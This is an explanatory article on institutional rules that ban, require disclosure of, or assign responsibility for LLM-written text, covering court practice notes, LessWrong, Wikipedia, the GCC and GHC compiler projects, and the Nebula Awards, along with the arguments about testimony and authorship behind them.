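# Human-only writing rules: defining, disclosing and detecting text written by language models

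## What human-only writing rules are and why they exist

A human-only rule requires a person to write the words of a document, or of a stated part of it. Courts set such rules for witness statements, some conferences for peer reviews, some forums for posts, and some prize juries and publishers for stories and novels. Nearly all of these rules are recent, because programs that write fluent prose became cheap and common only after 2022.

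Witness statements illustrate what such a rule protects. In September 2026 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled on the case of Jerome Gibson, who had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening with a blade and damaging property. The prosecution had relied on a victim personal statement, in which a victim tells the court how a crime affected them. The barristers Dolan and Hill (2026) report in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that a police officer had uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft's chatbot Copilot and asked for the "most impactful" statement possible. The officer wanted it to meet the higher harm category in the sentencing guideline and "to make a judge or reader weep".

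The sentencing judge recognised the statement as advocacy and relied on only two details from it, that the man had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he intended to kill her. The victim had said both in her interview. The Court of Appeal found that the statement had not increased the sentence and called the officer's conduct "deplorable".

Even if everything in the statement was true, a judge could not learn from it how badly the attack had hurt her, because the wording came from a program instructed to make each phrase as forceful as possible. If a lawyer had asked her why she chose a particular word, she would have had no answer. If she had more to say about how the attack had affected her life, the court did not have it in a usable form.

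Copilot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text in reply to instructions. The program uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it and repeats. The output is a string of ordinary characters that anyone can paste into a letter or copy out by hand. Unless the operator has built in a watermark (a statistical pattern for later recognition), nothing in that string distinguishes it from something a person typed. This is a difficulty for lawyers because ordinary text "rarely reveals whether it was written by a person", according to an essay on chatbots and free speech in Lawfare.

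A human-only rule therefore depends on who or what chose the words, not on who typed, copied or transcribed them. LLM-written text is text whose wording an LLM chose. Text that a victim copies by hand from Copilot's draft is LLM-written, but text that an officer types as the victim dictates it in her own words is not.

Anyone who enforces such a rule has to rely on evidence from outside the text or on an estimate. A detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether an LLM wrote it. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags, and its detection rate is the share of LLM-written texts it flags. The base rate is the share of all submitted texts that break the rule. Researchers can measure the first two rates on texts of known origin, but the base rate depends on who is submitting, and the person running the test usually has to guess it.

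### Three kinds of rule

An institution concerned about LLM-written text can ban it, require writers to disclose it, or allow it as long as a named person takes responsibility for it.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, bans the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements or character references. The ban is in its practice note, printed in the NSW Government Gazette as *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

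The federal court for the Northern District of Texas allows briefs prepared with generative AI but requires parties to disclose its use. Under the court's local rules of September 2024, the disclosure must appear on the first page under a set heading, and the judge may order the party to identify the parts prepared with AI. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, includes these rules among the examples in its consultation paper *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026).

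The Civil Justice Council proposed no new rule on AI for statements of case, the documents in which lawyers set out a party's claim or defence, provided that each bears the name of the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. One reason was that AI is being added to legal software so quickly that it may soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it. The final report of October 2026 kept this position, as Legal Futures reported in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), but recommended that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements.

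So one body wanted different kinds of rule for different documents within one court system. A judge can test a lawyer's argument by reading the cases it cites, but often has only the witness to rely on when assessing testimony.

The three kinds of rule also differ in what has to be proved to enforce them. A ban requires proof that a model wrote the text, and so does a disclosure rule when the writer has disclosed nothing. A responsibility rule doesn't require this proof, so a judge who finds an invented precedent in a brief can order costs against the lawyer or refer the lawyer to a regulator without knowing whether a program or a trainee made it up. Institutions also mix the kinds. The discussion forum LessWrong, for example, allows LLM-written text in labelled blocks but not in the author's own text.

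### The reasons for a ban

Bans deprive honest writers of a useful tool and are hard to enforce, so they need to serve a purpose that weaker rules would not. People offer five reasons for them, which do not all apply to the same documents.

**Testimony.** Some documents matter because they convey what a particular person knows, remembers or thinks. Examples include witness statements, victim statements, character references, and forum posts that report beliefs or experiences. Peer reviews also belong here, because an editor wants a specialist's own judgement. A commenter on one LessWrong essay illustrated the distinction with two imaginary posts. The first gives a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim in arithmetic, and the second contains first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If both posts turned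 out to be LLM output, the accounts would be worthless, but the number would keep its value because anyone can easily verify it.

Even routine documents can contain false testimony. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) lets an LLM update the documentation for his code, but removes claims that a feature "is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the LLM made up that rationale. His rule is to write any text himself if it expresses opinions or uses the pronoun "I".

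Another worry is that using an LLM may change what a witness remembers. Even before LLMs, English civil procedure called for statements in the witness's own words, where practicable. Judges there treat memory as "a fluid and malleable state of perception", in the words of the official statement of best practice, quoted by the law firm SHMA in *Tighter rules on witness statements from 6 April*. A final draft of that document (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2020) defined a leading question as one that hints at the answer wanted, or that puts words into a witness's mouth or information into their mind. An LLM's polished draft can also supply words and information, and a witness who finds its fluent version of events plausible may later remember them that way.

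Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to...* describes R v FGD, in which a prosecution witness had used AI to generate questions challenging their account, along with suggested answers. The Court of Appeal let the prosecution go ahead but confirmed that a witness's own use of AI to prepare can amount to coaching, which English law prohibits.

Some human-only rules exist because the writing is meant to show its author's ability, as in an exam essay, a writing sample for a job or an entry for a short-story prize. The author need not believe what they write, since examiners routinely set a position to defend. This reason rules out a human ghostwriter as firmly as an LLM. Which tools to allow is open to argument, because a spelling checker would spoil a spelling test but hardly matter in a test of reasoning.

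**Effort.** Writing takes time, which used to limit how much anyone could send. The essayist Gwern argues in his *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* that it should never take an author much less effort to write a comment than readers will spend reading it. This applies to any channel with more potential senders than readers, such as forums, magazine submissions, public consultations and court filings. Dolan and Hill write that AI-generated submissions to courts and coroners are often extremely long, repeat the same proposition several times in slightly different language, and give weak arguments as much room as strong ones.

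Effort is a weaker reason for a ban than it first appears, though, because other measures also limit volume. Neil Rose's *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, the incoming head of civil justice in England and Wales, suggested a strict page limit on outlining a case to help judges struggling with AI-drafted claims from people without lawyers. Gwern did not want a ban either, and would admit LLM-written text once a person had checked its references, fixed its faults and made it worth reading. That policy requires human effort regardless of who chose the words.

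**Legal value.** US copyright protects only works with a human author, a rule that a federal appeals court upheld in 2025 in Thaler v. Perlmutter. A publisher who pays for a novel is buying the exclusive right to sell it, and that right may not exist for passages an LLM wrote. The same applies to scripts, journalism and anything else whose owner expects to license it or sue over copies. The essay in Lawfare suggests that if courts protected human expression but not machine output, free-speech coverage might depend on whether a person created, selected, edited or adopted the words. Adopting an LLM's text may therefore be enough for free-speech protection but not for copyright.

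**Human data.** A linguist who studies how teenagers write, or a pollster who collects free-text answers, wants to measure people. If LLMs wrote some of the sample, the results no longer describe only people. Detector builders also need texts they know people wrote, so that they can calculate a false positive rate. Honest disclosure would often work as well as a ban for these uses, because the collector can drop the labelled items. Developers who gather text to train new LLMs fit this category less closely. Gwern asks that LLM output be improved until it is worth training on, which is a demand about quality rather than authorship.

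### The argument that LLM text is not testimony

Testimony carries most of the weight in defences of outright bans, and the fullest statement of the case comes from outside the law. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), the essay that drew the comment about the veterans, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in four steps:

1. Readers care about the words that someone shares with them, and care even more about the thinking that produced those words.
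2. As of 2025, LLM text has no such thinking behind it.
3. LLM text therefore cannot do the job in communication that a person's text does.
4. So people should not share LLM text as if someone had written it, and it is unwise to read it as though someone had.

Benson-Tilsen argues that how a paragraph was written matters, even though readers see only the text and a different process could have produced the same words, because readers do more than take in the text. They treat it as an assertion on which somebody has staked some reputation, and they roughly track how reliable that person has been on the subject. They ask what a term meant, what the writer considered and discarded, and how sure the writer is.

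Readers also trace claims to their origin. In the essay's example, David thinks that Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, David has only one source, which he can discover by asking them. When an LLM wrote the text, a reader who asks such questions is asking someone who did not choose the words.

Benson-Tilsen also challenges anyone about to post LLM text to justify doing so. If the text contains something surprising that the poster has not investigated, the poster does not know that it is true. If the poster has investigated it thoroughly, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is no reason to post it. The second claim is doubtful, because many people understand a subject well but write about it badly, slowly or in their third language, and the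 LLM's version may well be more readable than theirs. Benson-Tilsen would still prefer the clumsy version, because a reader can often work out what a struggling writer meant.

Commenters objected most to the premise that LLM text has no thinking behind it. They pointed to models that correct their own work and look up missing information. Benson-Tilsen replied that he meant LLMs lack deeper processes, such as those that create new concepts. That claim is about the models of a particular year, so a rule based on it would need revisiting with every new model.

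The argument does not need that premise. Benson-Tilsen wrote that even if LLMs turn out to be minds, their text "is not your testimony". When LessWrong's moderators explained their rule in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, they took the same view, that it is enough for someone else to have produced the text. A reader who asks why a poster is so confident of a claim should not be told that the poster did not write the sentence and, on rereading it, is not that confident. This argument applies equally to human ghostwriters, as another commenter on the essay observed, though ghostwriters were too expensive to become a problem on forums.

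A strong reply to this version is that a person can vouch for words that began with someone else by checking and adopting them. Courts accept this for witness statements. Dolan and Hill point out that no rule expressly requires witnesses to draft their own statements, and that police officers properly write them from what witnesses tell them. The contents must accurately reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, and the witness must read the statement, or hear it read, before signing it as true. The researcher Neel Nanda dictates drafts, has an LLM tidy them and then edits the result. On LessWrong, he proposed a similar pledge for such writing, that the author stands by the piece "as much as if I'd written it myself".

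The moderators did not dispute that such a pledge could be true. One of them answered, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call", and added that established users with high ratings get it wrong too, though less often than newcomers. The announcement's explanation is that an LLM editing a draft tends to rephrase, add qualifiers and swap vocabulary in ways that change the meaning, and its style makes the changes easy to overlook. This is an impression from months of moderating, not an experimental result. The moderators also judged four of Nanda's posts fine as they stood, so by their own account some people can vouch correctly.

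Benson-Tilsen also concedes part of the reply. He writes that his objection applies less the more a person changes LLM text, and he expects that anyone who checks the text properly will change a great deal of it.

How far a person can adopt a model's draft as their own seems to depend on what they can check it against. A lawyer can compare a brief with the law reports, and a researcher can compare a summary with the data. A witness has only their memory, which the draft may already have altered, and someone describing how sure they are of an opinion has little more to go on. Adopting the text is no defence in an exam or a prize competition, because a candidate may endorse every sentence of an essay without having been able to write any of them.

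## Defining the text that the rule forbids

The drafter of a ban on LLM-written text has to decide four things before anyone can obey it. The first is whether the ban covers only wording or also facts and ideas that an LLM supplied. The second is how much LLM-written text breaks the rule, from a single word to a whole section. The third is which parts of the document the ban applies to, and the fourth is whether an LLM's draft counts as a person's own text once that person has rewritten it.

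LessWrong's moderators have twice made these choices in public. Some of the forum's regular authors draft with LLMs, and they questioned the moderators closely about what the rule's wording meant.

### LessWrong's two definitions

LessWrong's first rule, adopted in 2025, did not define LLM-written text. Established users could use an LLM as a writing assistant if they added "significant value" beyond what it produced and vouched for the result. A rough guideline set a minimum of one minute of work per 50 words. Writers had to leave out information they had not verified or did not understand, and to avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". First-time writers could not submit any AI text.

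For established users, that rule targeted careless writing, regardless of who chose the words, and users soon found gaps in it. One asked whether having a long conversation with an LLM, which then did most of the writing, counted as adding significant value. Another suggested that a writer could comply by giving a vague prompt and proofreading the resulting essay. When someone objected that such an essay would fail on style, the reply was that the writer need only tell the LLM to avoid its usual style.

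In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators admitted that the style clause had amounted to a "de-facto ban on LLM use". They had enforced it mostly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones, which they attributed to how they had set up their moderation system. The clause itself can't have helped, because it covers text that still sounds like a chatbot's but not text that the writer has disguised, even when both writers used the LLM in the same way.

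The March 2026 rule instead classifies text by its origin. It defines "LLM output" as any text that an LLM wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards, and any text that a person wrote and an LLM then "substantially" edited or revised. The definition excludes computer code, text that an LLM only lightly edited, and text that a person wrote using facts, arguments or examples found with an LLM's help. Authors may still publish LLM output in marked blocks.

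A moderator told users that the new rule forbade very little that the old one had permitted. One user disagreed, because picking out the LLM's share of a draft several months old would take a lot of time. The moderator replied that any such draft must already have broken the old rule, or else the user had misunderstood the new one. But the user's objection was reasonable, because under the 2025 rule a writer could make a draft comply by checking and improving it. To comply with a rule about origin, the writer has to remember or record where each sentence came from, and few people keep such records before a rule requires them.

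### Wording or ideas

LessWrong's moderators regulate the use of LLMs for wording but not for research. A participant in *Tightening AI submission policy?*, a discussion among developers of the mapping program QGIS, argued for the same boundary. They said the project should not ban an email or code change that contains no LLM-generated text, however the author used an LLM beforehand, but should ban feeding someone's question into an LLM and posting the answer.

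One LessWrong commenter was more concerned about LLM-assisted research than about LLM wording, because LLMs get facts wrong. Another, who was unsure how to feel about such research, pointed to a post on solar storms that the moderators had featured. A user reported that an expert had found the post's plasma physics "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended featuring it conceded that it contained more errors than he wanted, but tentatively thought that its main thesis held. Someone replied to the first commenter that people could always do bad research, with a search engine or a poor source, and that the fault in each case is the writer's failure to check.

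That answer seems right for a forum, where a standard of accuracy covers false claims from any source, but it doesn't work for witnesses. A witness who learns a detail from an LLM and then describes it in their own words complies with a rule about wording but still gives contaminated evidence. This may be why the Civil Justice Council's proposed declaration extends to AI that "influenced" the substance of a statement.

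Even a rule about wording must distinguish words from ideas, because ideas are expressed in words. Under LessWrong's rule, text stops counting as human-written if its author "borrows language" from an LLM. One user said that an LLM had described a recurring experience of theirs as a mental process "having reached equilibrium". The user liked the expression and asked whether those three words now needed a label. Another user called the clause "completely unworkable", because anyone who discusses a subject with an LLM will pick up some of its terms and could not realistically mark every use. A moderator explained that the clause covered whole phrases, not specific terms or useful concepts, and gave the example of the headings that ChatGPT and Claude tend to write. He encouraged people to talk to LLMs while writing. His explanation narrows the problem, but "having reached equilibrium" is arguably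 both a phrase and a term, so it remains unclear whether it needs a label.

### How much LLM wording breaches the rule

The strictest threshold forbids any LLM wording at all. The developers of GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, debated a similar standard in July 2026. One contributor, who signs as Tom (2026), wrote that a single nonsensical or robotic phrase in an otherwise fine paragraph is enough to demoralise many readers and make them less trusting. Moritz Angermann, a developer who took a more permissive view, replied that assistive technology had changed one word of the email Tom was reading. If that tool was an LLM, the strictest rule would forbid the email, though no reader could have found the word. Two days later, Tom suggested a slightly looser standard, under which "human-written" could include text with a three-word phrase copied from a chatbot.

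Most rule-writers prefer a word such as "substantial". LLVM, another compiler project, requires contributors to label contributions that contain "substantial amounts" of tool-generated content. LessWrong's moderators attached a footnote to "substantially" that reads, in full, "We'll know it when we see it."

A LessWrong moderator, pressed by users, gave a rough test for telling light editing from heavy. Editing is light if an LLM suggests changes to a fairly small number of scattered sentences, and heavy if it rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs. This definition of light editing is generous, because it lets an LLM recast a sentence here and there. A narrower definition would allow only corrections to spelling, punctuation and single words, which leave the writer's sentence structure intact.

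The written rule depends on how the author made the text, but the moderators also judge the finished text. One wrote that a post's score on a detector and whether it "smells" of an LLM both count. Another thought heavy LLM editing was fine if a person was heavily involved at the start and the end, particularly when readers couldn't distinguish the result from human writing. Authors who are good at removing the traces of an LLM therefore get more freedom than the definition allows, which may bring back the unevenness of the 2025 rule.

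Neel Nanda, whose dictated and LLM-edited drafts came up in the discussion of vouching, objected that the definition groups together many kinds of assistance that involve very different amounts of human work. As he first read it, he would have had to label several of his most popular posts as LLM content. He wrote that he would have broken the rule or published on a personal blog instead. He preferred letting authors choose a tag from a scale of LLM involvement. A moderator replied that a "50% AI written" tag would not help, because a reader of "I was surprised by X" still could not tell whether anybody had been surprised. The moderator offered to check posts by authors in Nanda's position before publication and exempt those posts from labelling.

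A rule can also set a numerical limit. GCC, a widely used collection of compilers, adopted one on 29 July 2026. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (lechynte, 2026) reports that the project declines "legally significant" contributions that include LLM-generated content, where "legally significant" means roughly 15 lines of code or text. It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* adds that smaller edits from the same person can add up to a significant amount. Contributors can count lines, so this limit is easier to apply than "substantial". But GCC took the figure from guidelines about when copyright matters, so it suits a rule about legal ownership. It would suit a rule for witness statements less well, because 15 lines could hold the whole account of an attack.

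English Wikipedia's volunteer editors tightened their rule on LLM text twice in four months. On 24 November 2025 they adopted a guideline that LLMs "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (Willison, 2025). It did not forbid adding LLM paragraphs to existing articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors saw this guideline as a placeholder, and that its replacement won overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 of them. They accepted the replacement on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. In Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), an administrator explained that earlier proposals had failed because editors found them too vague or too rigid.

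Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may use an LLM to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages, under separate conditions. They may also ask an LLM to suggest "refinements" to their own writing and accept some of them after review, as long as the LLM adds no content of its own. By 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted the guideline, "refinements" had become "basic copyedits". An editor could defend a smoother version of a clumsy sentence as a refinement, but would struggle to call it a basic copyedit. The guideline advises caution because an LLM can go beyond what an editor asked and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text.

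That threshold remained in place in June, when Wikipedia's essay on large language models described the guideline as a "near-blanket ban" that permits basic copyediting and translation. The ban was still in force in October, when a volunteer discussed it in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). LessWrong's moderators rely on recognizing LLM text when they see it, but Wikipedia's March guideline required more than signs of style to justify sanctions, because some people write like LLMs.

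### Which parts of the document the rule covers

Few documents need the same protection throughout, so some rules cover only certain kinds of text. GCC exempts test cases, which are small programs used to check a compiler's behaviour. LessWrong exempts code. Wikipedia's guideline applies to article content but not to what editors write to one another.

The GHC developers drew almost the opposite line. Their draft policy let contributors submit LLM-assisted code and documentation but barred "AI-generated text in a direct conversation with a human reviewer". A reviewer asks questions to find out what the contributor understands, so an LLM's answer defeats the purpose even when it is correct. Jakobi (2026) thought this too restrictive, because a contributor may easily reach the limits of their understanding during a review. The objection is partly right for beginners, but a contributor who reaches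 those limits can tell the reviewer.

LessWrong's definition is harder to apply to writing that mixes human and LLM text. Several users call this "cyborg" writing, and one observed that good cyborg writing almost never divides into human and AI blocks. A moderator agreed that the categories did not fit such texts well, but feared that finer ones would be harder for authors and readers to understand. For text that an LLM summarised and a person then significantly edited, the moderators said to label all of it "LLM+Human".

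A rule that mentions only "the text" or "the body" also leaves writers to guess whether it covers titles, headings, abstracts and captions. These parts are short, writers often leave them until last, and an LLM can produce them in seconds. LessWrong counts a heading copied from an LLM as LLM content.

### Whether a person can make LLM text their own

GCC's ban extends to anything derived from LLM-generated content, so a contributor who cleans up a substantial piece of LLM-written code by hand cannot treat the result as original work, according to Slashdot's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code* (2026). LessWrong's definition, as written, also covers LLM text that a person has edited.

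LessWrong's moderators were more relaxed about people asking an LLM for suggestions on their own writing. One user does this but never pastes in the LLM's text, making every change by hand. A moderator said that this avoided the failure he was worried about, and that people who don't do it in serious writing are arguably making a mistake. He presumably meant writers who compose the new sentences themselves, since someone who retypes an LLM's suggested sentence is still using its language.

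The GHC draft was the most permissive. Peyton Jones (2026), one of the compiler's original designers, circulated a version on 21 July. Under that version, carefully reviewing and understanding every line an LLM helped to produce, revising it where necessary and taking full responsibility for it "constitutes human authorship".

Wolfgang Jeltsch, another developer, replied that an author is a person who created the work, and that someone who gave an LLM guidelines and checked what it assembled was only a reviewer. He suggested being honest and saying that GHC doesn't require contributors to be authors. Peyton Jones kept the word but added "for the purposes of this policy". He argued that it would be odd to make him retype a one-line change suggested by Claude if he would have written exactly the same thing. He wanted a person to take responsibility for every line. A third developer suggested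 calling this "ownership", which programmers already use to mean responsibility for a piece of code. That was the better word because it describes what Peyton Jones was asking for without making a claim about who wrote the code.

On 26 July Angermann tried to settle the vocabulary by proposing that text be called "human-written" only if a person had manually composed every substantive character. "Human-authored" text would be text that a person understands, selects, revises, adopts and takes responsibility for, "regardless of how individual parts of it were initially produced". He placed text whose production a person had delegated, guided, supervised or edited between these two categories. Tom replied that every definition except "human-written" seemed to let an LLM write large sections of the text. He preferred a line from an earlier draft: "the best way to take responsibility for every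 word is to write every word".

In the next revision, Peyton Jones explained that "authorship" did not mean "typed every word", and recommended but did not require that people write things themselves. Jeltsch (2026) had been willing to accept the first version as a compromise, but not this one. Two days later Ospald and Angermann, in *A shared statement on our environment in the face of LLMs*, set the definitions aside and asked contributors to attribute LLM-generated content clearly. Teo Camarasu, also a developer, objected to adopting the statement in place of a policy. The statement was weaker than GHC's existing rule that people should submit only what they could have created without AI. That rule is based on ability, so an expert may submit any amount of LLM text that they could have written themselves. Angermann agreed with the rule in principle but thought compliance was very difficult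 to judge. The argument was still going on in August.

Peyton Jones's definition suits code, which reviewers can run and test regardless of who wrote it. In a human-only rule, it would allow most of the text that such rules are meant to stop. If the victim in the Gibson case had carefully reviewed and corrected Copilot's draft and taken responsibility for it, the statement would have counted as "human-authored", even though the judge would have been reading Copilot's wording.

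### One paragraph with six histories

Suppose a writer produces a five-sentence paragraph explaining how a program frees memory it no longer needs. The paragraph could appear in a LessWrong post, a Wikipedia article or GHC's documentation. The table shows how the three rules apply to six ways of producing it, assuming the writer understands the finished paragraph and takes responsibility for it.

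| How the writer produced the paragraph | LessWrong, March 2026 | English Wikipedia, current wording | GHC draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed it unaided | Human-written | Allowed | Human authorship |
| Typed it, then accepted an LLM's spelling corrections | Human-written (light editing) | Allowed (basic copyedits) | Human authorship |
| Typed it, using facts an LLM had helped to find | Human-written, unless whole phrases came with the facts | Allowed | Human authorship |
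| Typed it, then had an LLM rephrase all five sentences | LLM output | Forbidden (rewriting) | Human authorship |
| Rewrote an LLM's draft by hand | LLM output if its phrases remain; unclear if none do | Unclear | Human authorship |
| Retyped an LLM's text by hand | LLM output | Forbidden (generating) | Human authorship |

The GHC column is the same throughout because the draft's test is whether the writer understands the text and answers for it. A separate clause required contributors to declare LLM use, and without that declaration a reader would not know that the last three paragraphs differ from the first.

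LessWrong's and Wikipedia's rules give the same result for the rephrased paragraph, but Wikipedia's result was less certain under its 20 March wording, because an editor could have called the changes refinements. The GHC developers also disagreed about rephrased text, in their case text by contributors who write in a second language. Angermann would have been very happy for these contributors to have an LLM rephrase their documentation in more idiomatic English. Jeltsch (2026) warned that people who leave the rephrasing to an LLM don't learn to write better.

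An LLM draft that a person rewrites by hand is the hardest case to classify. LessWrong's rule treats LLM text that a person has edited as LLM text, but it also permits a person to write from arguments developed with an LLM. A draft in which the writer has replaced every phrase fits both descriptions. Wikipedia's guideline bans the use of LLMs to generate article content, but it doesn't address LLM drafts that are reworded before they reach the article. GCC's policy would exclude the rewritten text as derived from LLM output if it is long enough to be legally significant.

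Suppose a prize jury asks only that entries be "wholly human". An entrant could read this as a rule about typing, which would allow the retyped LLM text and forbid the spell-checked paragraph, surely the reverse of what the jury wants. A rule about wording would exclude the rephrased and retyped paragraphs, but leave open whether one corrected word disqualifies the rest and whether the rewritten draft is allowed. A rule about ideas would exclude the paragraph built on LLM research, and might also exclude the one typed unaided if the writer learned the subject from a chatbot last year. Honest entrants will interpret the rule differently, and the most scrupulous will give up tools that the jury never meant to forbid.

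A jury that wanted to regulate wording could avoid most of this with a longer clause:

> The author must compose every sentence of the entry, including its title and headings. An LLM may correct spelling, punctuation and single words. Editing or retyping an LLM's sentence does not make it the author's. The author may use facts and ideas found with an LLM's help.

Under that clause, the first three paragraphs pass and the rephrased and retyped ones fail. The rewritten draft passes only where the writer composed new sentences instead of adjusting the LLM's. A writer who works with the LLM's draft open in another window may not be sure which they did.

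## Deciding which tools writers may use

To follow a clause that lets an LLM correct spelling but not compose sentences, writers must know when they are using an LLM, and many don't. Microsoft Word and Gmail have AI features that proofread text and suggest the next few words, the grammar assistant Grammarly runs on AI, and Google often places an LLM's summary above its search results. A novelist who has never opened a chatbot may still have accepted an LLM's wording without realizing it.

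A writer who knows what is in a program may still not know how much of their text it will change, because the same program can correct a comma or write the whole page. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) gave LLMs thousands of short messages, such as tweets and online comments, and measured how much of each original disappeared. When they told three models to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, the models changed 3 to 6% of the text. When they asked for help to "polish this message before I send it", one of those models changed 10% and another 36%.

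A rule can name the tools that writers may not use, or describe what a tool may and may not do. The Supreme Court of New South Wales did both in one document, and the two parts aren't quite consistent.

### Practice Note SC Gen 23

The court's ban on AI-generated witness statements is in Practice Note SC Gen 23, a set of instructions for lawyers and people who represent themselves. Paragraph 2 defines generative AI broadly, as AI that can create new content such as text, images or sounds. Paragraph 3 lists examples, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Google Bard, Copilot, Read AI and several products for lawyers. The court says the list is not exhaustive.

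Paragraph 6 then narrows the definition by excluding technology that merely corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes, translates or helps with formatting, as long as it does not otherwise generate "substantive content". It also excludes search engines that list websites without producing "an apparently personalised textual answer", and software that searches legislation, judgments or legal books.

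Lawyers may use generative AI for much of their own work. Paragraph 9B allows them to use it for chronologies, indexes, witness lists, draft submissions and summaries of documents. Under paragraph 9A, restricted material, such as documents produced on subpoena, may not be entered into an AI program unless the responsible person is satisfied that it will stay private, be used only for that case and not be used to train any model. Under paragraphs 16 and 17, the author of a submission written with AI must verify its citations and may not rely solely on another AI program to do so.

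The court is stricter about evidence. Paragraph 10 prohibits generating the content of a witness statement but allows work "merely preparatory" to drafting it. Paragraph 12 prohibits using AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or otherwise rephrase a witness's written evidence. Paragraph 13 requires every affidavit, witness statement and character reference to declare that nobody used generative AI in either of these ways.

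A witness cannot apply for an exemption for the statement itself. In exceptional cases, paragraph 15 lets a party ask the court for permission to use AI for an annexure or exhibit. The application must identify the program, its version, the proposed use and the benefit. Under paragraphs 20 to 22, experts may ask for permission to use AI for any part of a report. Those who get it must disclose which parts they prepared with AI and must normally attach a record of how they used it. The court's examples are software that analyses recordings, searches very large data sets or does statistics.

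An ordinary spelling checker is easy to classify under these paragraphs, but other everyday tools are harder. The court gives Google as an example of a search engine outside the definition, yet Google now often shows a written summary before it lists websites. Lawyers could argue over whether such a summary is "apparently personalised", though it does respond to the user's exact words. A witness who looks up the date of a storm and then describes the night in their own words is probably safe either way, because the search was preparatory. A solicitor who searches Google for a name from a subpoenaed document may have breached paragraph 9A, and cannot know beforehand whether Google will show a summary.

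Read AI, a meeting-notes tool, is on the court's list of generative AI programs, although paragraph 6 excludes transcription from the definition. Suppose a solicitor uses it to record an interview with a witness, and it produces a transcript and a summary. Paragraph 6 refers to "technology or functionality", so the sensible reading is that the definition covers the summary but not the transcript. Paragraph 9B allows the solicitor to read the summary, but pasting a sentence from it into the witness's affidavit would breach paragraph 10. A cautious solicitor who saw Read AI on the list might not record the interview.

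Grammar correction can also overlap with rephrasing. If a witness writes "me and him was stood by the door", a grammar assistant may offer "he and I were standing by the door". The facts are the same, but the corrected version no longer sounds like the witness. A solicitor could defend the change under paragraph 6, and an opponent could challenge it under paragraph 12.

The allowance for preparatory work has the same gap as any rule about wording. A witness who consults an LLM's chronology of the case while drafting may copy wrong dates from it, and the declaration in paragraph 13 would still arguably be true.

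The court has amended the note once, on 28 January 2025, a few days before it took effect. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *AI Practice Note* (2025), a one-page notice of the changes, lists the division of paragraph 9 into two, clarifications to paragraph 6 and to the last sentence of paragraph 10, and the word "solely" in paragraph 17. Paragraph 26 of the practice note provides for periodic review because the technology is developing quickly. The Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed the note in May 2026.

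### The Nebula Awards

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), whose members have voted on the Nebula Awards since 1965, tried a much broader ban. On 19 December 2025 it announced that works "wholly written" with LLM tools were ineligible. Authors who had used an LLM at any point in the writing process would have to disclose it, and the ballot would include a description of how they had used it. SFWA summed up the approach as "Trust the voters" in *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025).

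Members objected within hours. Sanford (2025), in *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage*, pointed out that someone could have an LLM create an entire story, change a few words and enter it, which was a fair reading of "wholly". He also argued that every partly LLM-written finalist, however clearly SFWA labelled it, would keep a human-written story off the ballot.

The board changed both rules the same day. *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025) prints the old and new texts together. The first rule now excludes works that LLM tools wrote "either wholly or partially". Under the second, authors who used LLMs "at any point during the writing process" must still disclose it, and SFWA will then disqualify their work. Three days later the board apologised for its "approach and wording" and asked members and the wider community in a survey how they saw LLMs being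 used.

The new wording closed Sanford's loophole but extended the ban to activities that few of his readers would have called writing. One of them asked whether using Google would now disqualify an author. Bernoff, in *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards*, gave four hypothetical cases:

- A writer asks ChatGPT whether anyone has already written on their theme.
- A writer asks Claude to find verbal mannerisms in a draft, so that the writer can decide whether to change them.
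- A writer uses no AI, but their editor does, and the writer accepts some of the editor's suggestions.
- A writer checks when a technology was invented, and follows the links in Google's AI summary to historical pages.

The author Erin Underwood argued similarly in an open letter that AI is now embedded in tools that writers cannot realistically avoid. The novelist Chuck Wendig quoted much of it in *My Open Letter to That Open Letter About AI in Writing* (terribleminds, 2025) and replied that he avoids AI all the time. He switches off suggestions wherever he finds them and has gone back to a version of Word without AI. That answers Underwood's argument for the writer's own computer, but not for Bernoff's third case, because a writer cannot switch off features on an editor's computer. Wendig also accepted that writers do not always know how far AI has spread into the services they use.

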